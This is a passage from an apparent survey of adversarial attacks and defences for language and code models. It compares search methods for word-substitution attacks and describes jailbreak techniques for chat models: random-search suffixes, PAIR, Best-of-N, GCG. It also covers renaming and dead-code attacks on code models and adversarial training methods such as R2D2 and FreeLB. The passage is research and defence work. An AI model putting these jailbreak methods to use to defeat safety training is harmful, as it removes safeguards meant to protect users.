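Each of these attacks used its own search and its own rules about permitted words, so their published success rates do not show which search is better. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared the searches on equal terms by running each one with the same three sources of synonyms, each with fixed filters for meaning and grammar. The sources were neighbours in a word-vector space and two hand-built dictionaries, WordNet and HowNet. Tests on BERT and LSTMs with three datasets gave 15 scenarios in total.

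The table shows their results for BERT on Yelp reviews, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets. Greedy search tries every replacement at every position before each edit, and beam search does the same while keeping the eight best texts. Particle swarm search uses a population of 60 texts and moves each towards the best found so far.

| Search | Vector neighbours | WordNet | HowNet |
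|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9% (61) | 53.9% (118) | 72.3% (279) |
| Words ranked by deletion, as in TextFooler | 33.7% (189) | 54.3% (238) | 91.9% (364) |
| Greedy | 39.5% (810) | 63.2% (1,480) | 93.2% (3,668) |
| Beam search | 42.7% (5,546) | 67.3% (9,674) | 95.6% (19,810) |
| Genetic | 37.6% (5,098) | 62.1% (8,257) | 89.3% (11,015) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 74.9% (28,971) | 96.6% (62,346) |

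The choice of permitted substitute words matters more than the choice of search method. With deletion ranking, moving from vector neighbours to HowNet raised the success rate from 33.7% to 91.9%. Keeping the vector neighbours and switching to the most query-intensive search raised it only to 47.2% and took about 107 times as many queries. Under the same conditions, genetic search beat beam search in only one of the 15 scenarios and used more queries in 11.

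Ranking the words helped less in the comparison by Yoo and colleagues than in Jin and colleagues' test against random order. With WordNet synonyms, ranked and random order differed by less than half a percentage point. This is probably because Jin and colleagues fixed the share of changed words, so a poor choice used up one of the few changes allowed. Yoo and colleagues let the search continue until it had tried every word, so a bad order mostly led to extra edits. Even so, ranking added almost 20 points with HowNet.

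The measured difference in robustness between two models also depends on the search method. With vector neighbours on Yelp, deletion ranking succeeded on 33.7% of reviews against BERT and 49.1% against the LSTM, a difference of 15.4 points. Particle swarm search succeeded on 47.2% and 54.9%, which halves the difference to 7.7 points. Much of BERT's apparent advantage under deletion ranking, which takes less computation, came from BERT failures that deletion ranking missed.

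No search method was best at every query budget. On Yelp, ranking methods did best with few queries, while greedy and beam search did better with more. On short sentence pairs, ranking often used more queries than it saved. With vector neighbours as substitutes, greedy search needed seven queries per successful attack against BERT, while deletion ranking needed 22. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) proposed even simpler rules, such as always choosing the permitted synonym farthest from the original word. The reasoning is that if every permitted synonym is acceptable, the least similar one is a good guess for which will change the model's prediction.

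### Checking the meaning of successful attacks

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether altered texts had kept their meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both well below the researchers' proposed minimum of 4. In one of TextFooler's successful attacks, a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which the classifier labelled negative, as many readers would.

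Earlier studies had been more favourable partly because their tests were more lenient. Alzantot and colleagues checked only whether people gave the altered text the same label as the original, and 92.3% of answers matched. Others asked people how similar two texts were, but Morris and colleagues point out that people may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning.

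The researchers then tightened TextFooler's filters until people, on average, roughly agreed that the edits preserved the meaning, and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp. Most of the original success rate therefore depended on edits that a careful tester might not allow, although some of those edits may have preserved the meaning, because a strict automatic filter also rejects harmless swaps. Some convincing failures survived the stricter rules. For example, changing "film" to "films" in a negative review that began "Skip the film" made BERT classify it as positive.

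Morris and colleagues also found that TextFooler had beaten the genetic attack in published results because TextFooler used looser filters. When both used TextFooler's original filters on short film reviews, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% and TextFooler's on 91.1%, though the genetic search used about 42 times as many queries.

### When the model returns only a label

Without probabilities, an attacker gets no sign of progress until the label changes. The attack in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) therefore first finds a misclassified text, then works back towards the original. It replaces words with random synonyms until the label changes or it has replaced 30% of the words. It then restores original words one by one, as long as the label stays wrong. Finally, a genetic search looks for versions closer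 in meaning to the original and discards any that the model labels correctly.

On IMDB, this attack cut BERT's accuracy to 1.1% and changed 3.13% of the words, compared with 13.6% and 6.1% for TextFooler. This is surprising because the attack has less information than TextFooler, but it does not show that probabilities are useless. The genetic stage can run for 100 rounds with 30 texts, and Maheshwary and colleagues reported no query counts. Their attack also tries to increase similarity, whereas TextFooler rejects any text below a fixed similarity threshold, so the two attacks searched different sets of allowed texts.

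### Random search on token probabilities

Some interfaces to chat models report the probabilities of likely next tokens, and an attacker can use these as a score. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) does this with random search. In outline, random search makes a random change to an adversarial suffix, queries the model, and keeps the change if it raises the log-probability that the reply starts with "Sure". The method resembles GCG but has no gradient for shortlisting promising tokens.

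This is a search because it keeps improvements. By contrast, RandomToken, a baseline in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), replaces all ten suffix tokens at random on every try, without using the results of earlier tries. Each try takes much less compute than a GCG step, so the researchers allowed RandomToken many more of them.

A suffix can produce "Sure" by changing the subject. With very long suffixes, Google's Gemma-7B often began with "Sure" and then answered an unrelated request. Suffixes of 60 tokens had the lowest success rate in that test, even though their average score was not the lowest.

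The attack also depends on what the model's host reveals. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* reports that around September 2023 OpenAI stopped returning probabilities for tokens in the prompt. Attackers could still reconstruct the score from other features at a higher cost, but a further change in March 2024 made this much more expensive. *PAL* (2024), which describes another attack on hosted models, estimates that returning all token probabilities would roughly halve the number of queries needed. A change to the interface can therefore make a model look more robust under a fixed query budget, even though its weights stay the same.

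### Rewriting by a second language model

Most published attacks on chat models need only the text of the reply, according to *SoK*, a survey by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026). Chao, Robey and colleagues introduced a widely used example, PAIR, in 2023. In PAIR, a second language model, the attacker model, writes a version of the request, and the model under test replies. A judge scores the reply, and the attacker model uses this feedback to write another version. The loop ends when the judge reports success or the budget runs out.

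PAIR has no fixed word list or suffix length, so in practice the allowed set is any text the attacker model can generate. For this reason, *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), which tests classifiers with suffix attacks, leaves PAIR out of its main comparison. An attacker model that can rewrite the whole example could change its correct label.

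The result and the computation required also depend on how well the attacker model predicts the responses of the model under test. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) measured one PAIR step at about 35 times the computation of sampling one more reply when Vicuna-13B attacked Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They suspected that PAIR succeeds partly because each step is another attempt, not only because the prompts get better. When they sampled 50 replies at each step, later GCG prompts consistently did better than the first, but PAIR's improved less.

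### Repeated sampling with small random changes

Best-of-N, which Hughes, Price and colleagues described in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), does without feedback altogether. The attack makes many copies of a request, each with small random changes such as altered characters, and samples one reply to each. It succeeds if the judge accepts any of the N replies. The researchers found that, for many models, the success rate roughly follows

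−ln(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. With made-up values a = 3 and b = 0.3, the success rate is 5% for one attempt, 47% for 100 and 83% for 10,000. Every tenfold increase in N roughly halves the left-hand side. Hughes and colleagues used the fitted curve to forecast success rates from a tenth of the samples. They found similar values of b for many models, which would mean that those models differ mainly in a.

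A mixture of easy and hard requests can produce such a curve. If a request succeeds with probability θ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − θ)^N. With 100 attempts, that is 63% for θ = 1% but only 1% for θ = 0.01%. Easy requests succeed early, and hard ones keep the average success rate rising slowly over many more attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats θ as unknown and varying between requests, and counts randomness in the judge as part of each attempt.

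Researchers dispute the exact shape of the curve. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success rates do not follow a clean power law. It argues that the limited size of other researchers' datasets could explain why they saw growth speed up at large N. Forecasts far beyond the measured range of N are therefore risky.

The formula also assumes that the attempts differ. If an attacker sends the same prompt 100 times to a model that always picks its most likely next token, the 100 attempts amount to one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking for this by dividing the number of distinct replies to each request by N. In its main tests, the typical value was between 0.97 and 1.

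Models also differ in how much their replies to the same prompt vary, so which one looks safer can depend on how many replies are sampled. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on 100 harmful requests against Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 3 1B, then sampled replies to the resulting prompts. With one reply per request, the attack succeeded on 37% of requests against Llama and 20% against Gemma. With 50 replies, it succeeded on 79% against Llama and 87% against Gemma. Gemma's rate rose more because it was more likely to produce an occasional severely harmful reply.

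## Attacks on code models

People have to judge whether a synonym keeps a sentence's meaning, but a computer can do much of this checking for code. A parser confirms that the changed program is syntactically valid, a compiler catches inconsistent names and types, and a test suite compares the results of both versions on the same inputs. Passing the tests doesn't prove that two programs always behave alike, and no general procedure can decide this for every pair of programs. Most attacks therefore use semantics-preserving transformations, which preserve behaviour by construction.

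### Renaming, dead code and rewriting

This made-up Python function adds up a list of prices:

```python
def total(prices):
    s = 0
    for p in prices:
        s = s + p
    return s
```

The next version returns the same sum for any list of numbers:

```python
def total(prices):
    queue = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(prices):
        queue = queue + prices[i]
        i = i + 1
    if False:
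        print("set")
    return queue
```

An attack may make three kinds of change to the code. The first is renaming an identifier, for example from `s` to `queue`. The attack has to change every occurrence and avoid names already in use. In *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, for instance, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) rename only local variables that the snippet defines, and skip any whose name matches a field.

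The `if False` block never runs, so it is dead code, which is code that has no effect on the result. A defender could try to remove such code before running the model, but Yefet and colleagues point out that no program can detect unreachable code in every case.

Replacing the `for` loop with the `while` loop is an example of equivalent rewriting, which needs the most care because the two versions can behave differently. A Python `for` loop also accepts values that another function produces one at a time. These have no length, so the `while` version would crash on them. Gradients are also little help with rewriting. An attack can use a gradient to compare thousands of possible names at once, but swapping two statements is a yes-or-no choice, which has no gradient.

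### Following the gradient to a new name

DAMP is the attack that changed a prediction from "sort" to "contains" by renaming one variable. It uses the one-hot calculation from HotFlip, with an entry for each variable name in the model's vocabulary. DAMP then renames the variable to the most promising name, runs the model, and repeats the process from the new name if the prediction hasn't changed as intended. Against code2vec, it tried the two most promising names and then the two most promising replacements for each of those, so it tested at most six names.

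Yefet and colleagues also attacked two graph neural networks, GGNN and GNN-FiLM, which process a program as a graph of linked elements. The networks had to choose which of two to five variables belongs in a blank in a C# program. Both process names character by character, so DAMP could build any string as a new name. In one example, DAMP renamed a variable in one method from `destination` to `scsqbhj`, and GGNN then filled a blank in a different method with `SourceType` instead of `DestinationType`. These two variables have the same type, so the program still compiles, but with a bug.

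The table compares DAMP with random names, with the same number of tries for each. An attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer on an item it originally got right.

| Model | Change | Random names | DAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | Renaming | 65.9% | 94.0% |
| code2vec | Unused variable added | 45.1% | 78.2% |
| GGNN | Renaming | 3.8% | 42.0% |
| GNN-FiLM | Renaming | 4.4% | 16.5% |

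The two graph networks, GGNN and GNN-FiLM, look equally robust under random renaming, but DAMP succeeds against GGNN more than twice as often as against GNN-FiLM. DAMP took up to ten gradient steps on GNN-FiLM and only three on GGNN, which strengthens the case that GNN-FiLM is more robust. The comparison with code2vec is much less informative, because code2vec chooses among about 200,000 function names and has far more ways to be wrong.

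Renaming a variable probably works better than adding an unused one because the new name appears in several places. Yefet and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it separately.

The researchers also tried a method that does not query the model. To make code2vec predict a chosen wrong label, it renames a variable to the name that occurs most exclusively in training functions with that label. This method beat DAMP on four of the ten wrong labels tested. For the label "run", it succeeded on 59.1% of functions, against 48.5% for DAMP. Some of code2vec's failures therefore come from patterns in its training data, which another model trained on the same functions might share. But the researchers found no significant evidence that failing inputs carried over between models trained on the same data, such as the two graph networks.

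### Where to change a program and what to put there

DAMP changes one variable and searches only for its new name. *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations* (Srikant, Liu and colleagues, 2021) added a search for the best sites to change, where a site is any place a change could be made. A small function with two local variables and three gaps where a print statement could go has five sites. With ten permitted tokens, there are up to 50 ways to change one site and up to 1,000 ways to change two.

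They write the changed program as

P′ = (1 − z) · P + z · u, with z₁ + … + zₙ ≤ k

Here P is the original program as a list of n tokens. The entry zᵢ is 1 if the attack changes position i and 0 otherwise, and uᵢ is the one-hot vector of the new token. The attack may change at most k sites. If a variable occurs several times, all its positions change together and count as one site.

To use gradients, the attack lets z and u take values between 0 and 1 and applies projected gradient descent, as Geisler and colleagues later did for chat models. It then draws a program at random from the resulting probabilities. The version that worked best alternates between improving the sites and improving the tokens, holding the other fixed each time. It also smooths the loss, which is jagged for programs, by averaging it over ten slightly shifted copies of u.

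The model under test was a small network that predicts a Python function's name from its body. The researchers used about 2,800 functions that it had named correctly, and measured an attack's success by the fraction of the name's parts that the model then got wrong. For a function called "set item", an attack that makes the model miss only "item" scores one half.

| Attack | At most 1 site | At most 5 sites |
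|---|---|---|
| Random sites and random tokens | 0% | 0% |
| Random sites, tokens chosen by gradient | 19.9% | 37.5% |
| Sites and tokens chosen by gradient | 23.2% | 43.5% |
| The same, with smoothing | 30.3% | 51.7% |

The second row is the strongest earlier attack, which applies several transformations in a row to the same program. The full set has four kinds of replacement and two kinds of insertion. The attack picks at random which transformations to apply and where, and uses the gradient only to choose the new tokens. Using the gradient to choose the sites as well added 3.3 percentage points with one site and 6.0 with five. Smoothing, which Srikant and colleagues applied only to the choice of tokens, then added another 7.1 and 8.2 points, so improving the search for tokens helped more than adding the search for sites.

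The zeros in the first row are surprising because random renaming defeated code2vec on two thirds of functions, while here five random changes did not spoil any part of any name. Code2vec is a different network, and the attack on it had several tries per function, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole discrepancy. The gap between random and gradient-guided changes appears in both papers, but its size varies too much from model to model for one figure to represent code models in general.

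The allowed edits also include some that change a program's behavior. Srikant and colleagues treat an inserted print statement as harmless. It doesn't change the function's result, but it adds a line of output, so a test that compares the two programs' printed output would reject it.

### Renaming with queries alone

*Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents a black-box renaming attack based on Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a statistical method for exploring a set too large to list. In each round, the attack picks a variable at random, draws new names from a large fixed collection, queries the model, and uses the returned probabilities to accept or reject a change. Because it occasionally accepts a change that weakens the attack, it can leave a dead end where a greedy search would stop. The first tests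 were on networks that classify programs by what they do.

The attack can pick absurd names. In a short C function called `buffer_empty`, it renamed `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. Yang and colleagues argue that this shouldn't count, because people also read code and would reject such a name in review. They cite a study of the Eclipse and Mozilla projects in which 21.7% of rejected patches had bad names or broke coding conventions. Their own attack, ALERT, renamed `buffer` to `queue`, and the model also got that version wrong.

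ALERT generates new variable names with a model trained to fill in hidden tokens. It splits a name such as `index2dict` into "index", "2" and "dict", uses the model to generate replacements that fit the surrounding code, and keeps the 30 candidates closest in meaning to the original. It then ranks the variables much as TextFooler ranks words, but adds up the drops in probability for all occurrences of a variable. A variable that appears three times with a drop of 0.02 each scores 0.06 and ranks above one that appears once with a drop of 0.05. ALERT renames variables greedily in that order and switches to a genetic search if that fails.

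Four programmers rated the new names from 1 to 5 on how natural they looked and whether they kept the original meaning. ALERT's names averaged close to 4 and the random ones about 2.

Yang and colleagues then compared the two searches using ALERT's names for both. They tested classifiers built on CodeBERT, a relative of BERT trained on code and its documentation, and on GraphCodeBERT, which also learns how values pass from one variable to another.

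| Task | CodeBERT, sampling | CodeBERT, ALERT | GraphCodeBERT, sampling | GraphCodeBERT, ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding vulnerable functions | 35.7% | 53.6% | 55.2% | 77.0% |
| Spotting functions that do the same thing | 20.1% | 27.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% |
| Identifying the author | 19.3% | 35.8% | 32.1% | 61.5% |

ALERT's search was better in every case. The models are harder to rank, because GraphCodeBERT failed more often than CodeBERT on two tasks and much less often on the third. ALERT also takes its candidate names from the pretrained model behind each classifier, so the two classifiers were attacked with different sets of allowed names and their failure rates aren't strictly comparable.

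The high rates for vulnerable functions should also be discounted somewhat, because both classifiers were right only about 64% of the time on that yes-or-no question before any attack. Many of their correct answers were probably borderline, so a small change could reverse them.

### Changing more than names

*CodeAttack* (Jha and Reddy, 2023) describes an attack on models that produce text or code instead of a label. The attack works much like BERT-Attack, using CodeBERT to generate up to 50 replacements for each influential token. A replacement must belong to the same token class as the original, such as keyword or identifier, but may contain one more or one fewer operator or bracket.

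| Task | CodeT5 | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating between C# and Java | 89.3% (37) | 97.7% (26) | 98.0% (21) | – |
| Repairing bugs in Java | 99.4% (31) | 99.4% (26) | 99.5% (25) | – |
| Summarising PHP | 82.8% (315) | 88.3% (204) | – | 87.5% (183) |

The figures in brackets are average queries per program. The success rates are very high and the query counts very low, but both depend on a lenient definition of success, which requires only that the output's similarity to a reference answer fall by a set amount. The average fall can be moderate, as with CodeT5 on translation, where the score fell from 74.0 to 61.7 out of 100.

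The set of allowed changes is also lenient. Jha and Reddy compare the operator changes to typing errors, and adding or removing an operator can change what a program does or stop it compiling. If the attack changes a calculation and the model translates the new one correctly, the translation no longer matches the reference and counts as a failure. These rates therefore don't measure robustness to semantics-preserving changes and aren't comparable with ALERT's.

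Adding dead code can change a program's structure without this problem. In *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns*, Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues (2023) collected a model's answers on sample programs and looked for code structures that tend to occur with a particular answer. Their attack uses a second model to turn such a structure into concrete code, then inserts that code where it cannot affect the program's result. Against a GraphCodeBERT classifier that identifies a program's author, the attack succeeded on 84.1% of programs, compared with 61.5% for ALERT. The structures come from the answers of the model under test, so each model again has its own allowed set.

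The renaming step in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) takes candidate names from programs unlike the one under attack, to make the names more likely to mislead the model. It then keeps the candidates most similar to the original name so that they still look plausible.

### Five attacks on the same three models

*An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest test of whether these attacks lead to the same conclusions about models. It applies five black-box attacks to CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART, which represent three common designs. Four of the attacks rename identifiers: Metropolis–Hastings renaming, this time free to use unnatural names; ALERT; ACCENT, which restricts new names to similar ones; and WIR-Random, which ranks variables by importance and then tries random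 names. The fifth, StyleTransfer, leaves names alone and generates up to 500 versions of the program with changes such as swapped loops, added dead code and reordered statements.

| Task | Model | Metropolis–Hastings | ACCENT | ALERT | WIR-Random | StyleTransfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same function? | CodeBERT | 47.1% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 35.0% | 0.4% |
| | CodeGPT | 43.9% | 23.6% | 6.6% | 35.4% | 0.3% |
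| | PLBART | 45.9% | 51.6% | 9.1% | 30.2% | 0.7% |
| Vulnerable? | CodeBERT | 57.1% | 31.1% | 4.2% | 18.2% | 22.0% |
| | CodeGPT | 29.7% | 25.0% | 4.8% | 13.1% | 9.0% |
| | PLBART | 25.1% | 35.1% | 17.3% | 22.2% | 25.6% |
| Summarising | CodeBERT | 93.8% | 64.9% | 48.6% | 79.8% | 30.0% |
| | CodeGPT | 87.1% | 21.2% | 23.5% | 52.9% | 6.7% |
| | PLBART | 90.8% | 53.7% | 54.4% | 62.0% | 14.5% |
| Average queries | | 1,614 | 160 | 1,946 | 213 | 446 |

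Which model is most robust depends on the attack. On vulnerability detection, PLBART fails least often of the three models under Metropolis–Hastings renaming and most often under each of the other four attacks. These gaps are too large to be sampling noise, since there were up to 4,000 programs per task. When the models judge whether two functions do the same thing, each is the most robust under at least one attack, although some of the differences are tiny.

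CodeGPT has the lowest failure rate on summarising under all five attacks. Across the whole table, it has the lowest rate in 11 of the 15 comparisons, and Du and colleagues conclude that it is generally the most resistant model. This conclusion fairly describes the average, but it would be a poor guide for someone who cares about one task and one kind of change.

Metropolis–Hastings renaming averaged 57.8% and ALERT 20.3%, but ALERT ranked higher when both used natural names. The difference comes mostly from the candidate names, not the search methods. Yoo and colleagues found the same with synonyms. ALERT used the most queries of the five attacks, so more queries did not make up for a restricted list of names.

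The same attack can have quite different success rates against separately trained copies of the same model. ALERT succeeded against CodeBERT on 27.8% of function pairs in Yang and colleagues' test and on 14.5% in Du and colleagues' test. Both teams used the same filtered set of pairs and nearly the same settings, but each trained its own copy of the classifier. The copies had similar ordinary accuracy, about 96% to 97%.

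Models look least robust when summarising code, even though an attack counts as successful only if the altered program's summary scores zero for overlap with the reference. Many of these failures may not be mistakes, because a function's name is often nearly a summary of it, so a new name can call for a new summary, as in Zhou and colleagues' `density` example. When Du and colleagues let the sampling attack rename only the function and its parameters, it still succeeded against CodeBERT on up to 88.8% of programs, compared with about 30% when it could rename only variables in return statements.

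### When the model writes the code

Most of this evidence concerns models that choose a label or write a one-line summary. Programmers now use models that are far larger than CodeBERT, which has about 125 million parameters, and that mostly write code. The natural way to judge these models is with unit tests, which run the generated program on known inputs and compare its results with the correct ones. ReCode, a fixed benchmark of naturally altered prompts, had already used unit tests to evaluate early code-completion models.

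*On the Adversarial Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models for Code* (Hossen and Hei, 2025) tests five open models and three commercial ones with an attack called DegradePrompter. GPT-4 Turbo reads a programming problem and adds one to three lines of misleading code or comments after it, such as an unused variable or a hint at the wrong approach. The problem and its unit tests stay the same. GPT-4 Turbo writes the lines in a single pass, with no search on the model under test, and every model gets the same lines.

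For comparison, the researchers also added lines chosen at random for each problem from a short handwritten list. One line sets up two pointers using a list called `nums`. If a model copies that line into a function with no variable called `nums`, the program will crash.

The main measure is the relative drop in pass@1, the chance that a single generated program passes all the tests, estimated from ten programs per problem:

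relative drop = (pass@1 on clean problems − pass@1 on altered problems) / pass@1 on clean problems

The table shows the results on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each.

| Model | Clean pass@1 | Drop, handwritten lines | Drop, DegradePrompter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OctoCoder 15B | 38.0% | 53.2% | 32.1% |
| CodeLlama-Instruct 7B | 40.1% | 25.7% | 25.4% |
| WizardCoder 15B | 55.3% | 32.0% | 34.4% |
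| DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct 6.7B | 72.6% | 2.8% | 15.7% |
| Phind 34B | 73.4% | 4.4% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 74.8% | 12.6% | 24.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 82.3% | −0.7% | 23.9% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 1.3% | 2.7% |

The ranking depends on the attack here too. Claude 3 Sonnet was the least affected by the handwritten lines and scored slightly higher with them, but DegradePrompter lowered its score more than that of the much smaller DeepSeek model. GPT-4o's score barely changed on HumanEval but fell 13.9% on MBPP, a larger set of simpler problems.

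The ranking also depends on whether losses are measured in absolute or relative terms. Under DegradePrompter, OctoCoder fell 12.2 percentage points, from 38.0% to 25.8%, and Claude 3 Sonnet fell 19.7 points, from 82.3% to 62.6%. Claude's absolute loss was larger, but OctoCoder lost a larger share of its correct programs. Hossen and Hei describe the commercial models as more resilient than the open ones, which holds for GPT-4o on HumanEval but is doubtful for the other two commercial models.

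The models recovered much of the loss when the prompt briefly warned them that the problem might contain misleading code and told them to ignore it. Gemini's pass@1 rose from 56.2% to 73.8%, almost its clean score, and Claude's rose from 62.6% to 72.0%. Evidently, the models could solve most of the problems but had been building on the extra lines because the user had supplied them. Assistants often should take a user's code seriously, so whether these results count as failures depends on what the tester thinks the user wanted.

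All three commercial models date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them several times. Newer models may be better at ignoring a stray line, but DegradePrompter never searched any model for its particular weaknesses, so these results cannot show how newer models would hold up against an attack that did.

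## Training and certifying models against attacks

Developers can use an attack to improve a model as well as to measure it. In adversarial training, they train the model on the failing inputs that the attack finds. Mądry and colleagues' formula for images carries over to text and code if the allowed set S(x) replaces the small pixel changes:

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

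The average E runs over training examples (x, y), and the inner maximum is now the loss on the worst permitted version of x. For a film-review classifier, one training step goes as follows:

1. The trainer takes a batch of reviews with their labels.
2. An attack on the current model searches the allowed set of each review and returns the version with the highest loss it can find, perhaps one with "discovered" in place of "found".
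3. The trainer adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss on these altered reviews.

After this update, "discovered" may no longer cause an error, but another swap may now cause one. The attack therefore has to search again on the new weights, and training repeats this cycle thousands of times.

With images, an inner search of K gradient steps requires K forward and backward passes, while ordinary training requires one. Text attacks need far more computation. *HarmBench* (2024), a test suite for attacks on chat models, reports that GCG takes 20 minutes per prompt on a 7-billion-parameter model with one A100 processor. At that rate, a single pass over 10,000 prompts would take 139 days. Training against faster attacks gives incomplete protection, as Jia and colleagues point out in discussing HotFlip. Its developers had only enough compute for a fast attack during training, and a slower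 search still fooled the trained models.

### Changing embeddings instead of words

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) avoids the search over words by adding a small change δ to the text's embeddings. The inner problem is then continuous, and projected gradient descent works as it does on pixels. The backward pass that computes the gradient for δ also gives the gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages the weight gradients from all K steps and then updates the weights once. An earlier method updated them after every step, so each δ was slightly out of date by the time the model trained on it.

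Zhu and colleagues designed FreeLB, an adversarial training method, to improve accuracy on unaltered text rather than resistance to attack. It raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. Image models, by contrast, usually lose accuracy on unaltered inputs when trained adversarially.

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to chat models. For each harmful request, the method takes ten gradient steps to search for a δ that makes a harmful reply more likely. It then updates the weights to make a refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely under that δ. The training data also includes ordinary conversations, since otherwise the model may learn to refuse everything.

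Training with perturbed embeddings made all five of Xhonneux and colleagues' models more robust on average to GCG, PAIR and a third text attack, although the perturbations were probably too small to reach any other token. They limited δ to between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding, and replacing a whole token usually means a much larger move. Fine-tuning one model in the same way but without the perturbations did not make it more robust. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a partial explanation. For a simplified, linear transformer, it derives an upper limit on the error under token attacks, and this limit falls as the permitted size of δ grows.

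Embedding-based training does not always work better than training on a fixed set of written attacks. *SecPO* (2026), which describes training a model to ignore instructions planted in its input, reports no advantage for any of six embedding-based versions on Llama-3.1-8B.

### Keeping a pool of suffixes

R2D2, the training method introduced in *HarmBench*, uses attacks made of real tokens and saves time by reusing suffixes from earlier training steps. It maintains a pool of 180 adversarial suffixes, each paired with the output it is meant to elicit. At each training step it draws eight of them, improves each with five steps of GCG on the current model, and trains the model to refuse. Every 50 steps it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the suffixes varied. This method adapts the suffixes as the model's weights change, though five GCG steps may be too few to adapt them fully. The full run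 of 500 steps took 16 hours on eight A100s.

GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests against a version of Zephyr-7B trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that R2D2 needs about 128 times as many passes through the model as their own method to find one adversarial example, and 299 times as many over the whole training run. The second figure assumes 2,000 steps of R2D2. With 500 steps, it would be about 75 if nothing else differed.

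Xhonneux and colleagues also found that a model trained with R2D2 reacted to the style of a request. The model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and it treated harmful requests the same way. The harmful requests in both the training data and the test were nearly all blunt commands, so some of the model's measured robustness came from refusing requests phrased as commands. Xhonneux and colleagues' own best result, no successful attacks on Phi-3-Mini, comes from only 40 requests and is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 7%.

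### Training models of code

For code, much of the search for attacks can happen before training. In *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020) applied eight kinds of change to every training program in advance, such as adding dead code or wrapping the body in an error handler. Each changed program had a hole for a new name or string. During training, a gradient step on the current model filled the hole, and the model trained on the most damaging version.

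They tested two networks that predict a function's name. Seq2seq reads the program as a list of tokens, and code2seq reads paths through its syntax tree. The table gives F1 scores before and after an attack that makes one change. F1 measures how well the parts of the predicted name match the right ones, and 100 is perfect.

| Training | seq2seq, Java | seq2seq, Python | code2seq, Java | code2seq, Python |
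|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.8 → 23.3 | 28.9 → 16.2 | 41.4 → 24.6 | 37.4 → 21.0 |
| Randomly changed copies added | 38.8 → 27.8 | 29.8 → 20.9 | 42.3 → 23.4 | 36.8 → 20.8 |
| Worst of the eight changes, holes filled at random | 40.0 → 27.5 | 36.6 → 29.8 | 42.3 → 28.1 | 37.6 → 22.5 |
| Worst of the eight changes, holes filled by gradient | 40.7 → 32.0 | 36.2 → 32.2 | 43.6 → 31.6 | 37.3 → 23.8 |

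With ordinary training, code2seq scores higher than seq2seq on Python under attack, 21.0 to 16.2, but after adversarial training it scores much lower than seq2seq, 23.8 to 32.2. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suspect that code2seq is harder to protect because one edit can alter many paths through the syntax tree. Part of seq2seq's gain reflects better general accuracy, since its score on unaltered Python also rose by more than seven points.

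Training against single-change attacks also helped against attacks that made five changes in a row. On a second Java dataset, a five-change attack cut the ordinary seq2seq model's score from 32.3 to 9.8 and the adversarially trained model's from 37.8 to 29.7. But all five changes came from the same eight kinds used in training, so the result doesn't show whether the training helps against unfamiliar kinds of change.

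Bielik and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, gained less robustness from adversarial training alone. Their models predict the types of variables and expressions in JavaScript and TypeScript, and the training made them 0 to 7 percentage points more robust. The researchers attribute the small gain to program length, since a model that reads hundreds of lines gives an attacker hundreds of places to make changes. They therefore removed connections from the program's graph until each prediction depended only on the parts of the program relevant to it. For example, `parseInt` returns a number whatever its arguments are named, so a model can predict that type without using the names, and renaming the arguments then has no effect on the prediction.

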